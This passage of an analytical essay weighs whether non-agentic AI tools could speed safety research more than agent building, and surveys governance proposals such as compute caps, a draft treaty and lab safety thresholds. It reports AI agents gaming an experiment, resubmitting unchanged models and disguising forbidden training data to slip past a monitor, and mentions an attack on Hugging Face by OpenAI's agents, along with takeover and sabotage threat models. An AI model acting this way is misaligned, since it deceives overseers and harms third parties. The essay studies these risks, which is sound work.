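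This would make the objection much weaker for medicine and most other sciences. It would not help with the third use, where the subject is AI itself. The narrow systems would also still bring in money that their owner could spend on chips. The approach also depends on the operator's security, since a thief who took the general system would get everything the narrow ones left out.

Governance has to cover whatever guardrails and security do not. Bengio and colleagues call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio goes further and wants companies, governments and the staff of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. Scientist AI would be very capable in the long run, so his position presumably depends on governments being able to tell a system like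 his from the ones he wants to stop.

Defenders can also argue that this restraint would only have to last from the time when tools became powerful until people knew how to build a safe agent, and that Scientist AI might shorten that period. But Bengio and colleagues also want to ask whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all. If the answer is no, the restraint would have to be permanent, while the tools that make agents easier to build kept improving.

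## Could tools speed up safety research more than the building of agents?

Karnofsky hoped that a capable tool would help people work out how to make agents safe, and Bengio has the same hope for Scientist AI. Both rely on differential technological development, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready in time. Here the protection is safety research, which according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes testing models, working out how they arrive at their outputs (interpretability) and getting them to aim at what their developers want (alignment).

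### The condition

Let $W_s$ be the safety work that remains before people can build a highly capable agent safely, and $W_a$ the work that remains before someone can build one at all. Both are in years of research without AI. If tools make safety research $s_s$ times as fast and the building of agents $s_a$ times as fast, then safety is ready first when

$$\frac{W_s}{s_s} < \frac{W_a}{s_a}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{s_s}{s_a} > \frac{W_s}{W_a}.$$

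In the earlier invented example, highly capable agents were ten years of unassisted research away, and tools cut that to seven by making research 1.43 times as fast. Suppose that safety needs twelve years of unassisted work:

- If tools also make safety research 1.43 times as fast, it is ready after 8.4 years, which is 1.4 years too late.
- If tools make safety research twice as fast, it is ready after 6 years, a year before the agents.

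Speeding up safety research and the building of agents equally never changes which finishes first. If safety research starts behind, it needs the larger speed-up, which in this example is a factor of at least 1.7. If only eight years of safety work remained, it would finish first even without AI, and tools would reverse that only if they sped up safety work by a factor of less than about 1.14. Nobody knows how much safety work remains. If a superintelligent agent can't be made safe at all, no speed-up is enough.

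The speeds also depend on how much developers invest in each kind of research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that 50% of computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. In its model, four times as much computing power makes capability research twice as fast. If safety research followed the same rule, moving five percentage points from capability to safety would make safety research 1.41 times as fast and slow capability research by 5%. These results rest on assumptions, but they suggest that developers could change the ratio of the two speeds a good deal while slowing capability research only slightly.

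### Carlsmith's case for using AI on safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the other, people use AI they can already handle safely to improve safety, which lets them handle more capable AI. He expects disaster if the capability loop can draw on huge amounts of AI labour while safety still depends on a few people, at least if the safety problem is hard and developers don't hold back.

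Carlsmith uses "safety" to mean more than alignment research. AI could also forecast the risks of the next model, fix security holes that a rogue agent might exploit, and help governments verify that everyone is keeping to an agreement. An advisory tool could contribute to all of these. Some of this work would help by slowing the building of agents, which lowers $s_a$.

He thinks the best time for this work is a "sweet spot" when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot take over, given people's precautions. He suggests that if developers can pause only for a limited time, pausing at that point might achieve the most, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for going slowly partly because doubling the pace of AI progress would halve the time people have to use each level of AI for safety research.

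In a footnote, Carlsmith says that an AI might be unable to take over because it isn't an agent. A tool-only rule would then be a way to stay in the sweet spot. But he also warns that people could use AI at this level to make rapid progress in capabilities.

Some of the objections he considers are also weaker when applied to tools. One is that power-seeking AI would sabotage safety research in particular, but a tool without goals has no reason to sabotage anything. Another is that any AI good enough to help would already be dangerous, but such a tool can't take over by itself. That leaves the worry that people won't be able to tell good safety research from bad, and the practical worry that AI will be able to do capability research long before it can do safety research.

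Alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised Carlsmith's framework in the comments, pointing out that humanity's survival depends on the safety and capabilities of every developer, not just one. The people who use tools for safety research may not be the ones who build the first dangerous agent, so their research helps only if it reaches the agent's builders and those builders use it.

### Getting research out of a predictor

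In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest a way for a non-agentic system to do research. They treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, much as another system might predict what a security camera will show. A prompt specifies which world the text comes from.

Someone could give the model a good alignment researcher's notes from the start of a project and ask it to predict the same researcher's notes from a year later. To predict them well, the model would have to work out what a year of thought would likely produce. The user would get the predicted notes without waiting a year.

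They think a model that only predicts would be easier to train than one with a more complicated objective. They expect this approach to work for abilities up to slightly beyond human level on individual tasks, and consider it the safest known way to get such abilities from language models.

The main danger is that the model might imitate the wrong author. If the prompt implies a year when AI writes most research, the most likely author of a brilliant paper on alignment may be an AI, possibly a malicious one, and the model would imitate it. Users can address this by choosing prompts that make a human author much more likely, but they may not notice when that fails.

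A prompt can also specify only what someone would observe, such as a paper appearing in a respected journal, so it can't ensure that the paper is correct. The method doesn't inherently favor safety research. Someone could ask for the notes of a researcher who had spent a year improving coding agents, then run the code to see whether the ideas worked. Notes on how to align a superintelligence would be much harder to test.

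### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares people who would hand alignment research to an AI with a client in a comedy video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to outsourcing any thinking that the client couldn't do alone.

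In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model continues the text the way such text usually continues. A colleague looks inside the model, finds no sign of deception, and their boss concludes that the answer is reliable. But the answer has almost nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Nobody lied, but they didn't notice the mistake, so they can't fix it by trial and error.

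Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding makes a client better at spotting errors. Scientist AI would remove the risk of a dishonest expert if it worked as intended, but its users would still have to know what to ask.

A later review of Wentworth's post argued that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, since otherwise even a person who had solved alignment could never convince anyone. This seems right, and it is why most people can use the work of specialists. But the reviewer accepted that nobody can easily test whether an AI that explains other subjects well will also explain alignment well, and that a reckless company might follow its AI's bad plan.

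Yudkowsky and Wentworth are less hopeful about checking, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, which sums up their worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI to do research that they can't do themselves, it may repeat their mistakes, and grading its work may not be much easier than producing it. The post's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, about how suddenly AI would advance, in which onlookers struggled to tell who was right. On this view, an AI's arguments about alignment would also sound reasonable, and readers couldn't tell whether they were correct.

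### Why safety results are harder to check

In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The examples below compare building agents with safety work.

| How people check the work | Building agents | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A score | The share of test tasks an agent completes | How often a model lies on a test of deception |
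| Experiments that people have to interpret | Why one training method works better than another | What happens inside a model when it lies |
| Argument alone | Which approach will eventually lead to AGI | Whether a safety method will work on an AI far more capable than any that exists |

Agent building and safety research both include work that can be scored and work that only argument can check, but agent builders can make a lot of progress using scores. Safety researchers probably need more of the work that only argument can check, because they want to know about systems that nobody has built. AI that learns from scores will therefore tend to help capability research more than safety research. Alignment is also a young field, so there are fewer good examples to train an AI on and fewer experts to judge its output.

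Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He expects experimental safety research to be about as easy to check as biology or physics. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the general problem, since a coding model that cheats on its tests causes problems for anyone building products. He would automate the experimental work first, then use that automated research to study how people and AI together can judge more abstract arguments.

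*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could go wrong even if no AI sabotages anything. Some alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so people and AI may both miss the same systematic errors. Everyone can tell that a research programme has failed if it finds no solution, but if it produces a convincing solution with a hidden error, developers will go ahead believing they have succeeded. By the inequality above, safety would appear to have finished first when it hadn't.

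### Automated safety researchers in practice

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from work that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to mitigate ten kinds of misbehavior in language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's false belief |
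| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when a user words it cleverly |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Secretly gains resources or does harm for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
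| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

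The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On a benchmark where a perfect model scores 1, it was

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that resisted 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards would have closed half of the gap to full resistance. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

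For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. These results make it unlikely that the agents had simply learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to come up with a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Starting from a human idea made no difference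 to an agent's results.

The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The strongest researchers at the leading companies might also have done better. The agents' ideas weren't very original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. The agents seem to have done well mainly by trying many versions of familiar methods quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

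In a further test, the agents ran on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, and tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the conversational test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples. This is encouraging for using today's AI to align its successor, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten failures.

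The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, and a few tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the monitor. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that cared more about its score could behave much worse.

Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test could take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "reliably" seems justified only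 for problems with good benchmarks.

### What a tool could have done

The automated researchers were agents, so a strict tool-only rule would have prohibited the experiment. Much of it could still have been done without agents. The benchmarks provide the evaluator that a search program like AlphaEvolve needs. A fixed program could give a model the survey and the leaderboard, ask it for a new method, train the small model and record the score. The agents began each attempt in a fresh session anyway and relied on a file of earlier results.

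The researchers' own tests support this. They removed parts of the system one at a time while the agents worked on sycophancy. Removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the shared results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. A program could supply both the survey and the shared results. But each test was run only once, and a fixed program might be worse at repairing code that crashes.

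With a purely advisory tool, a person would have to copy and run every method. If each took 15 minutes, 150 methods would take about 37 hours of the person's time, roughly a working week for each failure. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $5,600, while five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. Using the advisory tool would be slower and more expensive, but a research team could afford it. The results for human ideas in the study don't show how well this would work, because the participants could use AI only to find papers and write up their own ideas.

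A search program would help less with safety problems that have no benchmark. A tool could suggest tests, but someone who shares Wentworth's worries would want an expert to judge those tests.

### Methods that serve both

Anyone who can use a search program to make a model more honest can also use it to make the model better at coding, by changing the benchmark. Many other safety methods can also be used to make models more capable. Carlsmith points out that companies need ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks whether they care about safety or only want a better product.

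Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster that would predict whether a safety method will work before anyone runs the experiment. This tool would save safety researchers a lot of waiting, but it is almost the same as the world model that let developers train research agents three to four times as fast.

Even a small overlap between safety research and research on agents can matter. In the example where safety research goes twice as fast, safety is ready after 6 years, a year before the agents. If each year's worth of safety work also does a tenth of a year's worth of work on agents, research on agents advances by $1.43 + 0.2 = 1.63$ years' worth each year, and the agents arrive after about 6.1 years. Safety's lead shrinks from a year to less than two months.

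This is a reason to prefer safety work that helps agent builders less, such as better computer security or tests that reveal when a model is dangerous. Work that helps them more can still be worth doing, because an agent that does what people want is safer as well as more useful.

### Has anyone compared the two speed-ups?

None of these studies measured how much AI speeds up safety and capability research under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues tested capabilities only to make sure that they hadn't fallen. METR's estimate for Anthropic covered how fast the models were improving, with no matching figure for safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps people building new models, but an experiment on safety tasks alone can't answer that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be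 harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. This is plausible, and evidence that AI is most useful where a computer can check the answer supports it, but the paper doesn't measure the difference. An AI company may have made the comparison privately.

The system that Chen and colleagues built could provide a first answer. Researchers could give it safety benchmarks in half of the runs and capability benchmarks in the other half, then measure how long it takes to match what experts achieve in eight hours when they can test their ideas. If it took four hours on capability and two on safety, the speed-ups would be 2 and 4, and $s_s/s_a$ would be 2. Repeating the experiment with people using a chat window would give the ratio for advisory tools. The result would probably overstate how much AI speeds up safety research, because every task would need a score, and AI is likely to help least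 with work that nobody knows how to score.

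## What would a tool-only rule have to forbid, and could it hold?

Nobody has shown that tools speed up safety research more than they speed up the building of agents. Until someone does, supporters of tools need a rule that stops people from using the extra research to build agents. Karnofsky had security measures in mind, and Bengio wants laws and treaties as well. A law has to ban acts that inspectors can recognise, and building an agent involves several acts, often by different people.

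### Five possible targets

| A rule against | Route it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying agents | Open sale of agents to the public | Agents that a company runs on its own computers; scaffolds that users write |
| Training agents | Long practice in training environments | Scaffolds around models that have only learned to answer questions |
| Using AI for AI research | The research speed-up itself | Research by people alone; AI help that passes for ordinary programming |
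| Publishing methods and weights | Cheap imitation by outsiders | Work inside the leading companies; theft; rediscovery |
| Large amounts of computing | The largest new models, whether tools or agents | Agents built from existing models; algorithms that need fewer chips |

Regulators could enforce a ban on deployment fairly easily against a company that sells agents, because they can buy the product and try it. They would find it much harder to see what the company runs on its own computers, which is where agents would do AI research. Customers could also build agents themselves, since a scaffold can be as short as ten lines and anyone who can send questions to a capable model can write one. The model's owner might notice a customer whose every request contains the result of the last one, but not if the customer has a copy of the weights.

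The rule would also have to state how much a person must do for a system to count as a tool. AutoGPT normally waited for approval before each command. If the hotel's programmer clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading the commands, she obeys a rule that requires approval, but the agent makes the decisions.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which he calls meaningful human control. People would stay closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions. Where a system acts alone, its developer would have to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide that justification, though so far programmers can prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

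Training may be a better place to look for agents, because practice on long tasks is much of what made them reliable. An inspector could ask to see the environments and reward functions. But a model also becomes a better coding tool by practising against tests, so the rule would have to allow training on single answers and forbid training on long chains of actions. A developer who broke the rule would already have a base model and would need to do only the last part of the training. Scaffold search would also remain legal, and it can improve an agent without changing its weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

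Only a ban on using AI for AI research would remove the speed-up that the objection is about. It would have to cover advisory tools as well as agents. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, and a question about why a script runs out of memory could come from a hospital or an AI company. The ban would therefore work better if it applied to named companies instead of types of question. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude does suggests that inspectors could learn a lot from a company's records if the company kept them honestly. But the ban would require people to take back the large share of AI research that AI now does.

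Secrecy about methods slows imitators, but not the company that had the idea. It may not slow imitators for long, as CodeEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, suggests. It also makes outside checks harder. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence to keep its methods secret. The case for keeping weights private is stronger. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the web edition of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues for strict limits on releasing powerful models because people who download a model can usually remove its safety measures.

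Of the things a rule could target, computing power is the easiest to count. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre points out that designers could build controls into the chips. A chip could confirm its location, refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, or stop working when its owner's licence runs out. These controls would measure how much computing someone does, but not whether the result is a tool or an agent.

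### Aguirre's caps and liability

Aguirre wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He regards a system that lacks one of these properties as a tool that people can probably manage. His plan combines reports on computing use, caps on it, legal liability, and licences that become harder to get as systems become more capable.

The caps would start at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in total for any model's output and $10^{20}$ operations per second while a system runs. Aguirre roughly estimates that a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running a model perform about $10^{18}$ operations per second, so the speed cap would allow one system about 100,000 of them. A coding agent for a hotel would need far fewer. Aguirre accepts that caps this high probably would not prevent a dangerous AGI. He wants them mainly as a backstop against superintelligence, and he relies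 on liability to discourage companies from building AGI.

Developers of a system that combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be answerable for the harm. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for a safe harbour, where the usual rules on fault apply.

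The safe harbour rewards companies for making tools without requiring a precise ban on agents. But somebody else may turn a tool into an agent. Suppose a company sells a passive model, and a hotel owner puts it in a loop that cancels hundreds of genuine bookings. If the safe harbour still protects the company, the company has little reason to prevent such conversions. If it doesn't, the company has a strong reason to look for them, and perhaps to sell a less capable model.

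Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would probably make the model a worse research assistant, so it would reduce the speed-up as well as the risk that someone makes the model autonomous.

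None of the four parts targets researchers who use a passive system to design better AI. Aguirre expects tools to speed up medicine and physics, and the same tools would help people find better training methods. He acknowledges that better algorithms could force the caps down over time, citing a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year.

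### MIRI's draft treaty

Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought a treaty would have to limit research for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would also ban post-training, the stage that follows base training, above $10^{23}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

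Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose the treaty came into force without any limit on research. A model as capable as the largest one it allows would drop below the monitoring threshold, a hundred times lower, after

$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}.$$

If tools made this kind of progress 1.43 times as fast, as in the earlier invented example, it would take 2.9 years. Officials could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it is possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

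The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose training much more powerful or efficient, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored facilities. An international body would class each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, in which case the body would review the work. Signatories could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could continue work on applications such as drug discovery, provided it did not advance general abilities.

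This rule restricts the subject of the research, so it applies whether the idea came from a person, a tool or an agent. It addresses the objection to tools more directly than Aguirre's plan does. A company could still have an advisory tool, but could not legally use it to find a much better training method.

To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, which may be the most useful check for a tool-only rule. Nobody can monitor every question a researcher asks a chatbot, but a new training method has to go through experiments, and larger experiments need chips that inspectors can find. In the talk *What Would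 it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that it would still be difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The treaty is not a tool-only rule, however, because it would let people keep using existing models, including as agents, and would stop developers from training large new models even if those were tools. A frontier-scale Scientist AI would exceed the treaty's limit, so LawZero would probably need one of the exemptions it allows for specialised purposes such as safety.

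The treaty also depends on AI being too weak to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by running, as opposed to being trained. An inspector can separate the two fairly simply, because training needs much faster connections between chips. Slow cables would prevent training, but a model could still run on them and help researchers. This gap has grown since they wrote the draft, because METR later found that AI was responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Scher and colleagues had warned that controls would have to cover the running of models, and be more invasive, once AI could automate much of its own development.

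Whether the treaty would hold depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft therefore includes sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could leave after a year's notice, and during that year the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

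They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt any of this, and suggest building up to it in stages. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for starting with what inspectors can verify. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators who followed that example would probably leave out advisory use of AI.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

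The leading companies have written their own rules about AI research. These are voluntary safety frameworks, in which a company describes a dangerous level of ability and promises precautions if a model reaches it. The 2025 versions put the lines in these places:

- OpenAI's lower threshold was a model that helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its upper threshold was fully automated AI research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024.
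- Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Its upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the scaling of AI. By August 2026, the company's risk report was considering whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.
- Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and another for AI that can replace a team working on algorithms at about the same cost.

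Several of these thresholds measure how much a system speeds up research, whether or not it is an agent. A tool that only gives advice could cross OpenAI's lower threshold, since it can still be as useful as a good engineer. By setting such thresholds, the companies have in effect accepted that a sufficiently good tool is a risk.

Their main precaution at the lower thresholds is tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. This protects against a rival using the model to build agents, but not against the company doing so itself. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI went further at the upper threshold, promising to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. But full automation requires an agent almost by definition, so that promise would take effect too late to prevent one.

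The thresholds are also hard to apply. It was unclear, for example, whether Anthropic's July models had crossed one. The company that decides what counts as crossing a threshold has a product that depends on the answer, and it can also rewrite the framework.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Zvi Mowshowitz) reproduces much of the text. The signatories warn that AI might progress faster than people can learn to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated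 AI development.

The signatories ask for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It notes that the signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagree among themselves. Anthropic had similarly said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

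The statement is about speed, so tools matter to it only as far as they affect speed. This fits the objection better than a rule about agents would, because an advisory tool that doubled the pace of research would matter as much as an agent that did the same. But a speed limit needs a reliable way to measure speed, and METR's estimate for Anthropic remained very uncertain even though METR's researchers could work inside the company.

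Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that nobody raced. The usual solution is an agreement that everyone can check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare. He also said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its own model training. So a company will sometimes stop alone after a bad enough incident, but a tool-only rule would have to work before one happens.

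State politicians have made a more definite request. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they call on the leading companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. They do not regard this as a substitute for legislation, but say AI is likely to move faster than governments can.

No government appears to have adopted a tool-only rule, and existing laws mostly regulate other things. Aguirre criticises the European Union's AI Act for regulating what companies offer in Europe without preventing them from developing AGI, and for exempting military AI. The Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers AI that companies use internally, but mainly by requiring large developers to assess and report the risks.

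### Why people keep converting tools

Even a well-drafted rule would have to withstand constant demand for agents. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at and what to try. It also argues that people want things done. A driver, for example, wants to reach her destination, so she would rather have a car that drives itself than one that gives her directions.

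Branwen gives several cases of people gradually giving up control. In advanced chess, where each player may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's contribution shrank to preparing the program beforehand. In high-frequency trading, a firm that makes a person approve each trade loses to one that doesn't. The US Air Force had trouble finding enough people to oversee its drones, and Branwen thinks the overseers were slowly coming to approve decisions without really checking them.

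These cases suggest that a rule requiring human approval could fail without anyone openly breaking it. More recently, people at the company with the "2x mandate" reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of them.

Branwen concludes that a world of tools is an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains an advantage over everyone who hasn't. He accepts that regulation, or fear of a rare disaster, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. The companies' behaviour since then supports him. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the companies' work on agents to demand from users and enthusiasm among investors. It also makes the more radical claim that developers can't simply decide to make a docile tool, because training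 an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent. If that is right, a rule that allowed increasingly effective tools would eventually allow agents by accident. LawZero's proposed consequence-invariant training is meant to make AIs more effective without making them more like agents, but nobody has tested it at scale.

Branwen's argument is bad news for the rule's stability, but it also weakens the objection to tools. If tools are much less useful than agents, they speed up AI research less. Let $t$ be the research speed-up from tools and $a$ the speed-up from agents. In a year under a tool-only rule, people do $t$ years' worth of unassisted research, which agents would have done in $t/a$ years. So each year that the rule holds delays highly capable agents, compared with unrestricted development, by

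$$1 - \frac{t}{a} \text{ years}.$$

In the invented example, where $t$ is 1.43 and $a$ is 3.06, that is about half a year. With 1.2 for tools and METR's rough estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic's current use of AI, it is less than four months. If tools were as good as agents, the rule would gain no time, but nobody would have much reason to break it. A large gap between tools and agents makes the rule more valuable and more tempting to break.

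The delay depends on AI research, while the temptation comes from the whole economy, so the two effects need not be the same size. A government could allow weak agents that book rooms and answer customers, and concentrate on keeping agents out of AI research. That would remove much of the commercial pressure and keep most of the delay. But a booking agent and a research agent may use the same model, so the rule would depend on controlling how a small number of AI companies use it.

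### The comparison with human cloning

Supporters of a tool-only rule sometimes point to human cloning, a technology that society has largely held back. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned two monkeys. Cloning a person is probably possible, but there is no confirmed case.

The law has played a smaller part in preventing human cloning than people might expect. The United Nations adopted a declaration against it in 2005, but the declaration isn't binding, and the United States has no federal law that specifically bans the practice. Some countries that did legislate banned only the final step. In 2001, Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but allowed licensed research on cloned embryos. A tool-only rule would be similar, since it would permit the science and forbid one use of it. The British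 ban has lasted for 25 years even though the research made the forbidden step easier, which is some evidence against the idea that people will inevitably do whatever they have learned to do.

However, there is far less money in cloning people than in building agents. Cloning a person takes a clinic, a willing mother and nine months, while building an agent takes only a short program. Most people find the idea of cloning a person repugnant, whereas companies advertise agents. Cloning also often fails, which puts off respectable doctors. The Scottish team got one lamb from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team transferred 79 embryos to get two monkeys. An early agent that fails at a task usually costs its owner a few dollars, so developers have no similar reason for restraint.

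A single violation might also be enough to end a tool-only rule, whereas a rule against cloning can survive a few. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which violated a norm much like the one against cloning. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. His breach harmed the people it affected, but it did not help anyone else commit another. Someone who secretly built a capable research agent, however, could copy it thousands of times and use it to build a better one.

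Aguirre extends the comparison to armies, which have not raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although he thinks they probably could. He stresses that they chose not to, and that major powers have rarely let others stop them from developing a technology they badly want. He hopes governments will conclude that AGI would take power away from them, and so decide for themselves not to build it. Chip controls and inspections could then reassure each government that the others were not building it either.
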